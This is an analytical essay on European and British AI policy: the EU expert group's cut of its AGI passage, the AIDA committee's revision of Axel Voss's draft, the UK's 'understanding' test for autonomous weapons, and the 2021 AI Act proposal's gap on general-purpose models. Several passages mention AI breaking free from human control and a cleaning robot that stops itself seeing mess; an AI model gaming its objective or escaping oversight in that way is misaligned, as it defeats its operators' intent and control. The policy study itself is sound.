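The guidelines published in April cut nearly everything specific that the December draft had said about more advanced systems. They kept a short paragraph on longer-term concerns, which repeats that AI is domain-specific and calls for regular assessments. The examples moved into a single footnote, which says that some people regard AGI, artificial consciousness and superintelligence as long-term concerns and that many others find them unrealistic. The guidelines also dropped the draft's request to invest resources and its explanation of how a self-improving system might lose its alignment, so they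 no longer explain why some experts worried about AGI.

### Who wanted the change, and why

In *No red lines*, published in English by AlgorithmWatch, Klöver and Fanta report that two members, Virginia Dignum (whom they describe as an ethicist) and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the long-term concerns stayed in the document. The article overstates the cut when it claims that the section "disappeared completely" apart from a hint in a footnote.

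The same article presents the guidelines as a victory for industry. Of the 52 members, 23 came from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, or 26 including those from lobbying associations. Only four were experts in ethics. Slides by one of those four, Thomas Metzinger, on the European Parliament's website also list 23 members from companies, along with 19 academics and 10 members from civil society.

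Industry's influence explains the removal of the term "red lines" better than it explains this change. Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had to draw up a list of these red lines, things nobody in Europe should do with AI. The list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated facial identification, and AI systems that operate in disguise. According to Klöver and Fanta, industry members pushed to remove the term from the whole document, and the final version uses "concerns" and "tensions" instead. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC held Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the trade association Digitaleurope, chiefly responsible. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

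On AGI, however, Smuha writes in a footnote that the divisions often "did not at all reflect the stakeholder groups". She adds that every member had the right to publish a dissenting opinion and that none did. As the group's coordinator, she had an interest in showing that it worked fairly, but both people who reportedly threatened to leave were academics, which supports her account.

Klöver and Fanta write that the scenarios "went too far" for some members. The phrase is the reporters' own, so it can't stand in for Dignum's or Floridi's reasoning. There is still a strong general case for the cut, based largely on the purpose of the guidelines. The Commission had asked the group for practical steps that companies and public bodies should take, not just another list of principles. One of the draft's own examples was software that misreads a claim for medicine and wrongly refuses to reimburse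 a patient. A firm can test such software and compensate the patient, but it can do nothing about a self-improving AGI that may never exist. The group also had to reach consensus on the document. And readers who found artificial consciousness on the same list as face recognition might have concluded that the whole list was speculation.

In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives*, written for AlgorithmWatch six years later, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) also argue that governance suffers when superintelligence and AGI receive "outsized attention" while highly capable models already require urgent action. They write that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously, and like most of the expert group, they distinguish between long-term risk and AGI.

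These are good reasons for keeping section 5.5 out of a handbook for practitioners, but they are less persuasive as objections to the section's request for research resources. The group was also writing a separate set of policy and investment recommendations for the EU's institutions and member states. A request for research would have suited those readers better than it suited software companies.

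Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, had helped to write the long-term passage and was the most outspoken critic of its removal. He conceded to Klöver and Fanta that the scenarios were very unlikely, but insisted that the group should not ignore them. In a newspaper article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and complained that they "ignore long-term risks", though he also called them "the best in the world on the subject". In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Häggström (2019) shared his disappointment. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group left out of the guidelines.

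"Ignore" is too strong, because the guidelines called for regular assessments, although they were voluntary and nobody had to carry the assessments out. More broadly, Metzinger accused companies of "ethics washing", or prolonging debates about ethics to delay binding law. Critics such as Kate Crawford had warned that talk of superhuman machines distracts from the harm that AI does now. Metzinger wanted both the red lines on present uses and the passage on AGI, and the group gave him neither. Nobody can know what the group would have written about face recognition if it had left section 5.5 unchanged, but in this case a shorter passage on distant risks did not come with firmer language on present ones.

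### AIDA's first draft

As AIDA's rapporteur, Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, was responsible for drafting the committee's text. His main worry was that Europe was losing a technological race. In the European Parliament's *Draft Report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* of 2 November 2021, he warned that without swift action the EU would become "a digital colony of China, the US and other states". He called falling behind an "existential threat" to European democracy and prosperity.

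He was much calmer about the technology itself. He wrote that AI has no "magical powers" and that Europe did not need to rewrite its laws completely "to prevent intelligent machines from taking over". Like John Launchbury of DARPA, he divided the history of AI into a wave of hand-written rules and a wave of learning from data. He said that AI at the time was still confined to narrow specialities, such as chess and face recognition, and that it "does not understand the actions it performs". He concluded that it was "still not more than a tool that provides recommendations and predictions".

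His next example contradicts that conclusion. Voss described the self-driving car as a combination of narrow systems that map the surroundings so that the vehicle's operating system "can make the appropriate decisions". A car that steers itself through traffic does more than recommend, and if it does not understand its actions, other people on the road have more reason to worry. Voss took the lack of understanding as a sign that AI was tame, though Emily Bender and her colleagues had treated it earlier that year as a source of danger.

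Voss then turned to people's fears. Many of them, he wrote, rest on "hypothetical concepts" such as general AI and superintelligence, which could in theory lead to machines that break free from human control. He saw "significant doubts" about whether anyone could ever build such AI. By contrast, the vast majority of systems in use were "almost or even completely risk-free". His reasoning was roughly this:

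1. Current AI solves only narrow tasks and does not understand what it does.
2. Only hypothetical kinds of AI, which may be impossible, could break free from human control.
3. Almost all the systems now in use carry little or no risk.
4. Therefore only a very small number of uses need rules, and public debate should concentrate on AI's potential.

The conclusion about rules follows from the third premise alone. The first two don't support it without the third, because a narrow system without understanding can still do harm. To get from the first premise to the conclusion, Voss needed another premise, that such systems seldom hurt anybody seriously.

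His own examples make that doubtful. The first system he lists as nearly risk-free is automatic translation, the technology behind the Palestinian man's wrongful arrest. That case shows that the risk depends on who acts on the output, though not that translation software is dangerous in general. Voss also counted kinds of use rather than the number of people affected. Even if most kinds of use are harmless, a single risky one, such as software that decides who receives a state benefit, can affect millions.

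### The committee's revision

Members of the committee then amended the draft. In the European Parliament's *Report on artificial intelligence in a digital age*, dated 5 April 2022, they kept the draft's structure and much of its wording, but qualified most of its claims and changed the conclusions drawn from them.

| Subject | Voss's draft, November 2021 | Committee's report, April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
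| How AI works | Algorithms learn from data and identify patterns | The same, with "probabilistic models and algorithmic prediction" added |
| Understanding | AI "does not understand the actions it performs" | AI "is not designed to fully recognise" its actions and lacks intelligence "in a human sense" |
| What people fear | Machines that "could even break free from human control" | Machines that outperform human intelligence "in many areas" |
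| Whether such AI is possible | "Significant doubts" | "Doubts" |
| Systems now in use | The vast majority are "almost or even completely risk-free" | The majority are "low-risk" |
| What needs rules | Only "a very small number of use cases" | "Some use cases" |
| Discrimination | Not mentioned in the passage on fears | Lawmakers need to address it |

The committee strengthened the mechanism claim and weakened the understanding claim. Its new wording on understanding is unclear, since a reader cannot tell what it would take for a program to "fully recognise" an action. The members also made smaller corrections, changing "the appropriate decisions" to "decisions" in the passage on self-driving cars and adding decision-making to the predictions and recommendations in the general description of AI. But they kept the description of AI as "no more than a tool that provides recommendations and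 predictions".

The most important change is in paragraph 16. After setting out the doubts about superintelligence, the members wrote that they believed, "nevertheless", that lawmakers need to address the risks which AI-based decisions pose now. They called it "demonstrably clear" that some systems used without safeguards had already caused harm such as racial and sex discrimination. Their argument runs as follows:

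1. Current AI solves only narrow tasks and does not have intelligence in a human sense.
2. Many fears concern general AI and superintelligence, which may be impossible.
3. AI systems used without safeguards have already caused racial and sex discrimination.
4. Therefore lawmakers need to address the present risks of AI-based decisions.

The conclusion again depends on the third premise, together with the unstated and uncontroversial premise that lawmakers should act on serious harm once someone has demonstrated it. The word "nevertheless" suggests that the members knew the first two premises did not help them. They offered the harm as a reason to legislate despite the doubts about superintelligence. The case for laws against discrimination would be just as strong if engineers proved that superintelligence was possible.

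Parliament adopted the resolution on 3 May 2022. Its summary, *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* (2022), gives the vote as 495 to 34, with 102 abstentions. The resolution was very long, so the vote is weak evidence of what members thought of superintelligence. The summary begins with the global competition for technological leadership. The committee had cut the phrase "digital colony" from its introduction, but Voss returned to it in the final debate. Science Business's *Parliament gives EU a push to move faster on artificial intelligence* (2022) quotes his warning that Europeans who lose their lead will resign themselves to "the status of digital colonies". His concern with competitiveness did not depend on whether machines understand anything, and it may explain his wish for few rules better than the argument about narrow AI does.

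### What the priority inference needs

Voss used the premise that current AI is narrow to argue that very little needed regulating. The committee kept the premise and called for action against discrimination. The expert group's draft had paired almost the same premise with a request for research into catastrophes. These conclusions are too different to have come from the premise, so each must depend on something else.

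Readers could also take the committee's text to make a stronger claim, that present harms should come before distant ones, though the members never wrote this. They called the distant risks hypothetical and asked lawmakers to deal with the present harms. A reader who treats this as a ranking has to supply a reason for it, and at least three are possible.

One assumption is that a demonstrated harm always takes priority over a possible one, however large the possible harm. Few lawmakers accept this in other fields. They require containment buildings for nuclear reactors that have never leaked, and they pay for flood defences before a flood happens.

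Another argument appeals to rights. A state that knows its citizens are suffering unlawful discrimination has a duty to stop it, whatever else it might do with the money. This argument fits the European texts well, because both bodies based their recommendations on fundamental rights. On this view, no calculation can override the duty to stop discrimination, but the state may still fund research on other risks unless it can afford only one of the two.

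The third is that money and attention are scarce and do more good when spent on present harms. Whether that is true depends on quantities that neither text estimated. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government has €10 million to spend. Spending it on audits of software that screens job applicants would prevent discrimination that costs victims €40 million. A catastrophe caused by advanced AI would cost €1 trillion and has a probability of 1 in 1,000, so the expected loss is €1 billion. If spending the €10 million on research instead reduced that probability by 1%, it would save €10 million on average, less than the audits, but if it reduced the probability by 10%, it would save €100 million, more than the audits.

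The narrowness of current AI is relevant to the probability of the catastrophe, but not to the size of the loss or to how much the research would achieve. Its relevance to the probability is also limited, because today's systems are weak evidence about those of 20 years from now. A sceptic might reply that figures like 1 in 1,000 are guesses, and that multiplying a guess by a trillion can justify anything. That is a fair objection to the calculation, but it applies equally to someone who puts the probability near zero on the grounds that AI is only statistics.

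Voss also assumed that only general AI or superintelligence could escape human control, and neither he nor the committee examined that assumption. But the cleaning robot in the White House report, which stops itself from seeing mess, acts against its operators' wishes without being general or superintelligent. Voss himself had written two paragraphs earlier that machine learning made AI systems "more complex, autonomous and opaque". If a reader accepts his assumption, doubts about superintelligence seem to rule out all autonomy risk, including the risk that narrow systems already posed.

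The AIDA committee removed Voss's words about breaking free from human control and did not replace them with any discussion of autonomy risk. It asked for "full human oversight" wherever AI systems pose high risks to fundamental rights, now or in the future. Lack of understanding is a good argument for that demand, because a program that does not understand what it is doing will not notice when its instructions lead to an absurd result. In the same paragraph, the committee wrote that the level of risk depends on the likelihood and severity of harm, and that lawmakers should take account of the precautionary principle where justified. The expert group had used much the same test in December 2018 to argue for research on AGI. The committee applied it to particular uses of AI, but never to the hypothetical systems it had mentioned three paragraphs earlier.

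## What happened when Britain made "understanding" part of its definition of an autonomous weapon?

Axel Voss's draft for the European Parliament included the claim that AI does not understand its actions as background. The British Ministry of Defence used the same idea to define autonomous weapons. Under its 2017 doctrine, a weapon counted as autonomous only if it could understand what its commanders wanted. The ministry thought no existing machine could, so it concluded that Britain had no autonomous weapons, however much its weapons did by themselves.

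### The 2017 definition

The test appears in the Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), a guide for commanders and planning staff. The guide defines an *automated* system as one that responds to its sensors by following preset rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. An *autonomous* system is "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and uses that understanding, along with what it perceives, to bring about a desired state. It can choose among several courses of action without depending on human oversight, and its individual actions may be unpredictable even if its overall activity is predictable.

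The ministry had a practical reason for separating the two words. Drones had for years been able to take off, land and hold altitude on their own, and manufacturers often called them autonomous. The ministry told its staff to use the terms carefully, particularly with the media, because Britain's policy on autonomous weapons and its interpretation of international law depended on them. It acknowledged that other countries used the words differently. It also wrote that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing them", and that such systems were unlikely to exist "for many years, if at all". The pledge therefore relied on a forecast of what machines would be able to do, as well as on the claim about understanding.

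### A drone that hunts radars

Suppose an air force launches a drone that circles over enemy territory for several hours. It carries a list of radar signals, and when it detects one, it dives at the transmitter and explodes. Nobody approves the target or can call the drone back.

The drone passes much of the ministry's test. It picks one transmitter out of several without human oversight, and its operators cannot know beforehand which one it will hit. But it does not understand the commander's higher-level intent, which may be to let a group of aircraft cross the border safely. It would attack a listed radar even if the aircraft had already turned back. It therefore fails the understanding requirement, and the ministry would class it as automated because it follows predefined rules.

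The House of Lords committee and *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) collected other governments' definitions, which differ from Britain's.

| Government | What makes a weapon autonomous | Does the drone count? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention | Yes |
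| Netherlands | It selects and attacks targets that match set criteria, and nobody can stop the attack once launched | Yes |
| Norway | It searches for, identifies and attacks targets with no operator intervening, outside tight limits of place and time | Probably |
| France | It has no link at all to the chain of command; such weapons "do not currently exist" | Unclear |
| China | It is lethal, beyond human control, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to learn | No |
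| United Kingdom | It understands higher-level intent and direction | No |

Other countries also had demanding definitions, but Britain's was unusual in requiring the weapon to understand. Most of the others are based on what the weapon does and what people can still do to intervene.

The ministry's two categories also leave a gap. Suppose the drone recognises tanks with a neural network trained on photographs. It still does not understand its commander's intent, so it is not autonomous. But it does not fit easily under "automated" either, because nobody wrote its rules and nobody can read them off the network. Engineers may be able to predict little of what it will do, as with the classifier that mistook a distorted image of a panda for a gibbon. Even if a trained network counts as a fixed set of rules, with millions of numbers in place of a few instructions, knowing those rules does not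 make its output predictable. The ministry treated automated systems as the simpler case because their output was supposed to be predictable from their rules.

### The Lords object

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence examined the definition in its April 2018 report. Its witnesses disagreed about whether the Israeli Harpy, an existing weapon much like the drone above, was autonomous. Alvin Wilby of the defence company Thales said that it loiters over an area and decides which target to go for, and he counted it as autonomous. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, thought its computer system was too simple to qualify. Kitty McKendrick, an army major and visiting fellow at the think tank Chatham House, would not call a weapon "genuinely autonomous" if it has been told to look for certain features, since it is then following a predictable program.

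McKendrick's argument is the best defence of the ministry's distinction. It is also a reason to distrust "autonomous" as a category of weapon, because the witnesses disagreed far more about the label than about what such weapons do.

Sharkey still objected to the ministry's test, saying it set the bar so high as to be effectively meaningless. He gave the committee eight definitions from other governments, and the peers found that none appeared to set the bar as high as Britain's. Sharkey has called for a ban on autonomous weapons, so he was not a neutral source. But Taddeo and Blanchard compared twelve definitions from states and international bodies and also judged the British threshold "atypically high".

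The committee called the definition "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments and thought that "understanding" could be taken to imply some degree of sentience. It was concerned that Britain could not contribute much to international talks on autonomous weapons while it defined the central term so differently, and that the lack of clarity could lead the country into "an ill-considered drift into increasingly autonomous weaponry". It did not find that any particular British weapon had already escaped scrutiny. The peers wanted a definition the same as, or similar to, the one used elsewhere. Article 36, which campaigns for a treaty to keep weapons under meaningful human control, reports in *Lords AI committee* that they asked for a panel of military and AI experts to agree on the wording and for the change to follow within eight months.

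### The reply, and a small shift

The government's formal reply to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, published on 28 June 2018, did not change the definition. In a written answer to the UK Parliament, the ministry said that the United Nations' expert group on lethal autonomous weapons had not agreed on a definition. That group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers.

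By November, seven of the eight months had passed. *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* (2018), in Parliament's official record, Hansard, records a complaint from Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former Labour defence secretary. He said the government's policy was still to wait for the outcome of the experts' discussions, which were about to enter a fourth year. The ministry was right that there was no agreed wording to adopt, but the Lords had argued that Britain's own position was one of the obstacles to agreement, and waiting did nothing to remove it.

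The ministry's thinking shifted a little in a May 2018 concept note, *Human-Machine Teaming (JCN 1/18)*. Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) describes a short annex in which the ministry distinguished several uses of the word "autonomy". Engineers and soldiers may apply it even to simple mechanical devices. In ethics and law it implies agency. The ministry said its own definition belonged to this ethical and legal usage, and added that no machine would have ethical or legal autonomy in the foreseeable future. It then called the word "more useful" when it refers to a relative capability to accomplish a task.

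This explains the original definition better than the 2017 doctrine does. The ministry was reserving "autonomous" for something that could make decisions in the sense that a person does. JASON's scientists had made much the same distinction for the Pentagon a year earlier, between free will and merely following complicated rules. The third use of the word differs because it allows degrees of autonomy and does not mention understanding.

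Article 36 called the shift "subtle" and did not regard it as a new definition. It thought pressure from campaigners and Parliament, especially the Lords, had probably prompted the shift. The Lords' influence is hard to judge because the note came out only a month after their report. Article 36 also advised Britain not to rush into a new definition, and instead to work out how much control people must keep when a weapon identifies targets and applies force to them.

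### What the test measured

A test of understanding classifies weapons by an inner property, but the danger to people near a target depends on what a weapon does. The radar-hunting drone is just as destructive whether or not it understands why the air force launched it, and its lack of understanding may even make it more dangerous. Taddeo and Blanchard note that machines could not yet assess a situation precisely enough to identify legitimate targets, as the laws of war require. A soldier who understood the purpose of an attack might hold fire on finding a radar beside a crowded shelter. Under the ministry's definition, a weapon that lacked this judgement did not count as autonomous.

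An inner property such as understanding is also hard to check. Inspectors can test on a range whether a weapon chooses targets without an operator, but they have no comparable test for whether it understands an order. People can disagree widely about what would count as understanding, as Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment shows, so two inspectors who agreed on everything the weapon did could still classify it differently.

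Under this definition, Britain was promising not to develop weapons that it believed nobody could build. Article 36 observed that such a promise could look progressive without constraining anything. Taddeo and Blanchard made the same criticism and thought that AI was "very unlikely" ever to gain the abilities in the definition. They cited Luciano Floridi, one of the two members who had reportedly threatened to leave the European expert group over its passage on long-term concerns. Taddeo and Blanchard thought the definition useless because they shared the ministry's low opinion of what machines could understand.

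British forces still had to use automated weapons under the laws of war and the chain of command, and the ministry still reviewed the legality of new weapons before they entered service. But the definition removed any special commitment about machines that choose their own targets.

The ministry's concern with agency is relevant to responsibility. If a machine cannot understand an order, nobody can sensibly blame it for a massacre, and a person has to answer for what it does. But that is a reason for close human control over weapons that lack understanding, and the ministry itself held that all weapons lacked it.

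### From a high bar to no definition

The ministry gradually stopped relying on the word "understanding". Its Defence AI Strategy of June 2022 set out a five-step scale, from a machine operated by a person to a "highly autonomous" one that makes independent decisions within goals set by people. The ministry's policy also referred to "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A witness told a later UK Parliament inquiry that the government had been "visibly uncomfortable" with the term "autonomous weapons systems" but had at least offered the wording about identifying, selecting and attacking targets in its place. That wording describes what a weapon does, much as the American definition does. The ministry eventually withdrew the 2017 doctrine, as its page for *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)* records, and replaced it with a publication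 on air power.

The ministry adopted no new definition to replace the old one, which surprised a second Lords committee that spent 2023 studying AI in weapons. UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), a summary of the committee's December report, quotes the ministry's explanation that such terms "have acquired a meaning beyond their literal interpretation". The ministry had also said that a narrow definition could soon become outdated and hinder international talks.

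The committee replied that a definition need not mention any particular technology. For example, one witness to the UK Parliament inquiry suggested defining an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. This definition covers air defences on warships and even landmines, as a very rudimentary case. It will still apply when the software changes. Some readers will think that including landmines makes it too broad to be useful, but a government can define a category broadly without banning everything in it.

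The committee proposed two definitions. A *fully* autonomous weapon can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force on its own once someone switches it on. A *partially* autonomous one makes some of its own decisions in functions such as identifying or engaging a target.

The Ministry of Defence, in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), declined to adopt either. It argued that the laws of war already prohibited the outcomes that worried the committee. It also feared that campaigners would use any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain weapons, and that hostile states would ignore the treaty while using it to hold back responsible countries. The ministry thought this especially dangerous with Russia at war in Ukraine. In 2017 it had wanted precise terms because law and policy depended on them, but by 2024 it was avoiding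 them, partly because they might become the basis for new law.

The ministry's last argument was better. The committee's wording defines a weapon by what it could do, whatever controls its users impose. A ban based on that definition could therefore cover a missile system able to choose its own targets, even if its operators had disabled that function. The same ability also carries different risks in different places, and the ministry thought that more autonomy might be acceptable at sea than in a city. So a test of capability can also miss what matters, though by less than a test of understanding does. This is a reason not to ban everything that meets the definition, but a weaker reason to have no definition, since the government could define the capability and then set rules for its use.

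The peers debated the response on 19 April 2024 (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate*, 2024). Browne compared regulating weapons without defining them to making a suit for a man "whose measurements are shrouded in secrecy". He understood that the government was using NATO's definition of "autonomous", which is based on a system's ability to decide and act towards desired goals, but he noted that it did not explain words such as "goals" and "parameters". Lord Lisvane, who had chaired the committee, warned against AI in the command of nuclear weapons, partly because people might take its outputs for facts when they were "statistical correlations". He used this claim about mechanism to argue for tighter control. Earl Attlee sided with the ministry, arguing that a definition might exclude developments nobody had foreseen.

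The Earl of Minto, answering for the ministry, repeated in the House of Lords that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing them". In 2017 the same promise came with a definition that made it almost impossible to break. By 2024 Britain had dropped the definition, and listeners had to guess what the promise covered. Lord Hamilton of Epsom had already raised the case of Phalanx, a gun on most of the Royal Navy's major ships that can identify incoming targets and fire on them automatically. Phalanx appears to be fully autonomous under the committee's proposed wording, unless shooting down a missile does not count as lethal force. Hamilton argued that it saves sailors' lives and that nobody should want to ban it. He may well be right, but the minister's statement that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons is true only under some definitions.

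In a report from the 2024–25 session, the Commons Defence Committee urged the Ministry of Defence to become an "AI-native" organisation, according to Computer Weekly. The committee also called for talks with allies on shared approaches to the ethical use of autonomous technologies.

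## What did the rules drafted before ChatGPT cover, and what did they leave out?

The European Commission's proposed AI Act of 21 April 2021 left out military systems. To decide which civilian uses of AI needed binding rules, it sorted systems by what their makers meant them to do. This works for a program that ranks job applicants, but not for a language model, which can rank job applicants, translate a contract or write computer code, and whose maker may have none of these uses in mind. Several organisations told the Commission about this problem within four months, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared.

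### Techniques, objectives and purposes

The European Commission counted software as an AI system if its developers had used at least one technique listed in an annex and the software could pursue "human-defined objectives" by producing, for example, predictions, decisions, recommendations or content. The annex covered machine learning, approaches based on logic and knowledge, and statistical approaches together with search and optimisation. An expert system from the 1980s and a fairly ordinary statistical model would both have qualified.

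This definition describes mechanisms and makes no claim about understanding. Its wording on human-defined objectives closely follows the OECD's 2019 definition. That wording does not exclude language models, since people choose both the training task and the requests that users type in. But it does not distinguish between the objective people write down and what a system does to meet it, so the cleaning robot that blinds itself to mess still counts as pursuing a human-defined objective.

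The Commission then divided uses of AI into four tiers. It proposed to ban a few practices, including citizen scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live face recognition by police in public places. Most of the duties would apply to high-risk systems. Chatbots and deepfakes would need a notice or a label. All other uses would face no new obligations, though the Commission encouraged voluntary codes of conduct.

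A system could become high-risk in two ways. One was to be a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that already needed an outside inspection. The other was to have an intended use in one of eight areas:

- biometric identification
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

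The Commission could add uses to this list later, but only within the same eight areas and only if they were at least as risky as those already listed.

Much therefore depended on a system's *intended purpose*, which the Commission defined as the use its *provider* intends, as stated in instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name.

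### A hiring filter and a language model

Suppose one company trains a program on a client's past hiring decisions and sells it as a tool for ranking applicants, while another offers a general language model like GPT-3 over the internet and advertises it for generating text.

| Question under the 2021 proposal | Hiring filter | General language model |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an AI system? | Yes, machine learning that produces recommendations | Yes, machine learning that produces content |
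| Is it a banned practice? | No | No |
| Is its intended purpose on the high-risk list? | Yes, under employment | No, generating text belongs to none of the eight areas |
| What must the provider do before selling it? | Manage risks, check the data, write documentation, build in logging and human oversight, test accuracy, register the system in a public database | Nothing specific |
| What must the provider do afterwards? | Monitor it, correct faults, report serious incidents within 15 days | Nothing specific |
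| Must people know that they are dealing with a machine? | Only if it interacts with applicants | Only if the provider intends it to interact with people |

The hiring filter's provider would have to examine the training data for bias and make sure the data were "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". If the client had mostly hired men, the provider could not let the program learn that preference. The instructions would have to state how well the filter performed for the groups it was meant to assess. An employer using the filter would have to follow those instructions, monitor its performance and suspend its use if it seemed to endanger people's safety or rights.

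For employment, as for most of the eight areas, the provider would assess its own compliance before the sale, with no outside check. Aislinn Kelly-Lyth, a legal researcher at the University of Oxford, listed this lack of external supervision among her main concerns about what the Act would do for workers.

The proposed fines give some idea of what the Commission considered most serious. A company that broke the data rules faced a fine of up to €30 million or 6% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, the same maximum as for a banned practice. For failures of human oversight or robustness, the maximum was €20 million or 4%. This suggests that the Commission was somewhat more concerned about bias than about control, although the data rules also covered errors and gaps.

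No comparable duties applied to the language model. The labelling rule for deepfakes covered images, audio and video, but not text. The Commission wrote in a recital that suppliers of pre-trained models should cooperate, "as appropriate", with the companies that build on those models. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law, and they guide interpretation but do not create duties.

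If a software firm built a hiring product on the language model, it would become the provider and take on every duty in the middle column. It would have to vouch for training data that it had never seen and that the model's developer had no clear duty to show it.

An employer might also skip the software firm, paste 200 applications into the model and ask for the best ten. This could expose applicants to the discrimination that the Commission wanted to prevent. But the model's developer never intended it for recruitment, and the employer has put nothing on the market. The Commission's rule for people who change a system's purpose and its provisions on "reasonably foreseeable misuse" both applied only to systems that were already high-risk. A court might have decided that the employer had put a hiring system into service and was therefore its provider, but the text left this open.

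A law written with bias as a main target could still fail to cover bias from a model that had no declared purpose. The gap was therefore wider than the question of machines that act beyond human control.

### What the proposal required on control

The European Commission was aware of autonomy risk. The *Explanatory Memorandum* to its proposal notes that EU governments had asked in October 2020 for action on the opacity, complexity, bias, unpredictability and "partially autonomous behaviour" of certain AI systems.

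The articles on high-risk systems reflect that request. People overseeing such a system had to be able to notice "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", to disregard or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. They also had to be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The system had to withstand errors, faults and deliberate attacks, such as inputs designed to make it fail. In another recital, the Commission wanted high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, built-in constraints that "cannot be overridden by the system itself".

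That last phrase could come from a paper on AI safety, but the Commission had ordinary machines in mind, including robots it called "increasingly autonomous" and software that helps run the supply of water, gas and electricity. Seven months later, Axel Voss's draft for the European Parliament assumed that only general AI or superintelligence could break free from human control, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's phrase.

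But all these duties applied only to high-risk systems, so neither they nor the rules on bias covered a general language model. Cars, trains and aircraft remained under their own safety laws, which legislators were to bring into line later. Testing did not need to "go beyond what is necessary" for the system's intended purpose. A company testing a hiring filter would check its rankings but would have no duty to find out whether the underlying model could also write malicious software. The rules covered products on the market or in use, but not models that a company was still training or used only for its own research.

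The Commission wanted to regulate only where a problem already existed or where officials could reasonably expect one soon. This set a priority, but it also relied on officials to predict which problems were coming, and language models were causing problems before the law was in place.

### Who saw the gap

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organised the Asilomar conference on AI principles, wrote its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) for the Commission's public consultation. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recalls that the institute and others warned in that consultation that the proposal had no way to deal with general-purpose AI. Uuk works for the institute and has an interest in showing its foresight, but the position paper's date, 4 August 2021, supports his account.

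According to a reading note on the position paper, the institute's first recommendation was to take account of AI's full and future risks. Its example was an existing problem, GPT-3's tendency to produce sentences linking Muslims with shootings, bombs and murder. The institute is best known for worrying about catastrophe, but it used evidence of bias here because a general model can cause both kinds of harm, and the proposal addressed neither at the source.

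Six days later, Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* (2021). They welcomed the proposal but thought that its eight high-risk areas were not enough, and that the way officials identify high-risk systems might also have to change as the technology did.

The Future of Life Institute developed its argument the following year in *Future Proofing The AI Act* (2022), which pointed out that a flaw in a general-purpose system can spread to every application built on it. The anti-Muslim bias might turn up in news articles, teaching materials and chatbots, and small companies would discover it only when they experimented with the model. The institute wanted obligations on these systems before and after they reached the market.

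In June 2022 Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties joined Uuk in criticising the original exclusion as a danger to fundamental rights and safety. *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (Shrishak and Uuk, 2022) cited a large language model that Meta had just released to researchers. They judged that the first attempt to fix the exclusion, made six months earlier, still did not deal with the harms.

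### Three attempts by the Council

That first attempt came from the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate laws under a presidency that changes every six months. The Slovenian presidency added an article on general-purpose AI to the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), dated 29 November. Selling or using such a system would not, by itself, make it subject to the law. Anyone who then sold it, used it or built it into a product for a regulated purpose would count as the provider.

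Under this text, the employer with 200 applications would now clearly be responsible, and the model's developer would have no duties under the Act. Uuk describes the text as the earliest hint that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment, though it only exempted the developers of such AI.

The Slovenian negotiators knew what such systems could do. In the same document, they added a mention of "generative AI systems" that produce text, video or images. They also changed the definition of AI to require that a system work out how to reach its objectives through "learning, reasoning or modelling", mainly to exclude traditional software from the law. Voss had written that same month that AI does not understand the actions it performs, yet governments were making a form of reasoning part of the legal test. There is no sign that they meant to take sides in a philosophical dispute.

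A reasonable argument for the exemption is that many of the Act's duties make sense only once a system has a purpose. For example, a system's accuracy must suit its intended use, and its data must represent the people it will assess. The developer of a general model cannot say who those people will be, and most of its customers may use it for harmless purposes. But only the developer can inspect the training data or retrain the model. A recruiter who discovers that the model marks down applicants with Muslim names can do little except stop using it.

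France took over the presidency in January 2022 and moved towards the opposite solution. In May, according to the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), it was reviewing the member states' comments and considering moving the article near the front of the law. France's proposal that month would have required the developers themselves to manage risks, govern their data, write documentation, and meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity if their systems might be used for high-risk purposes.

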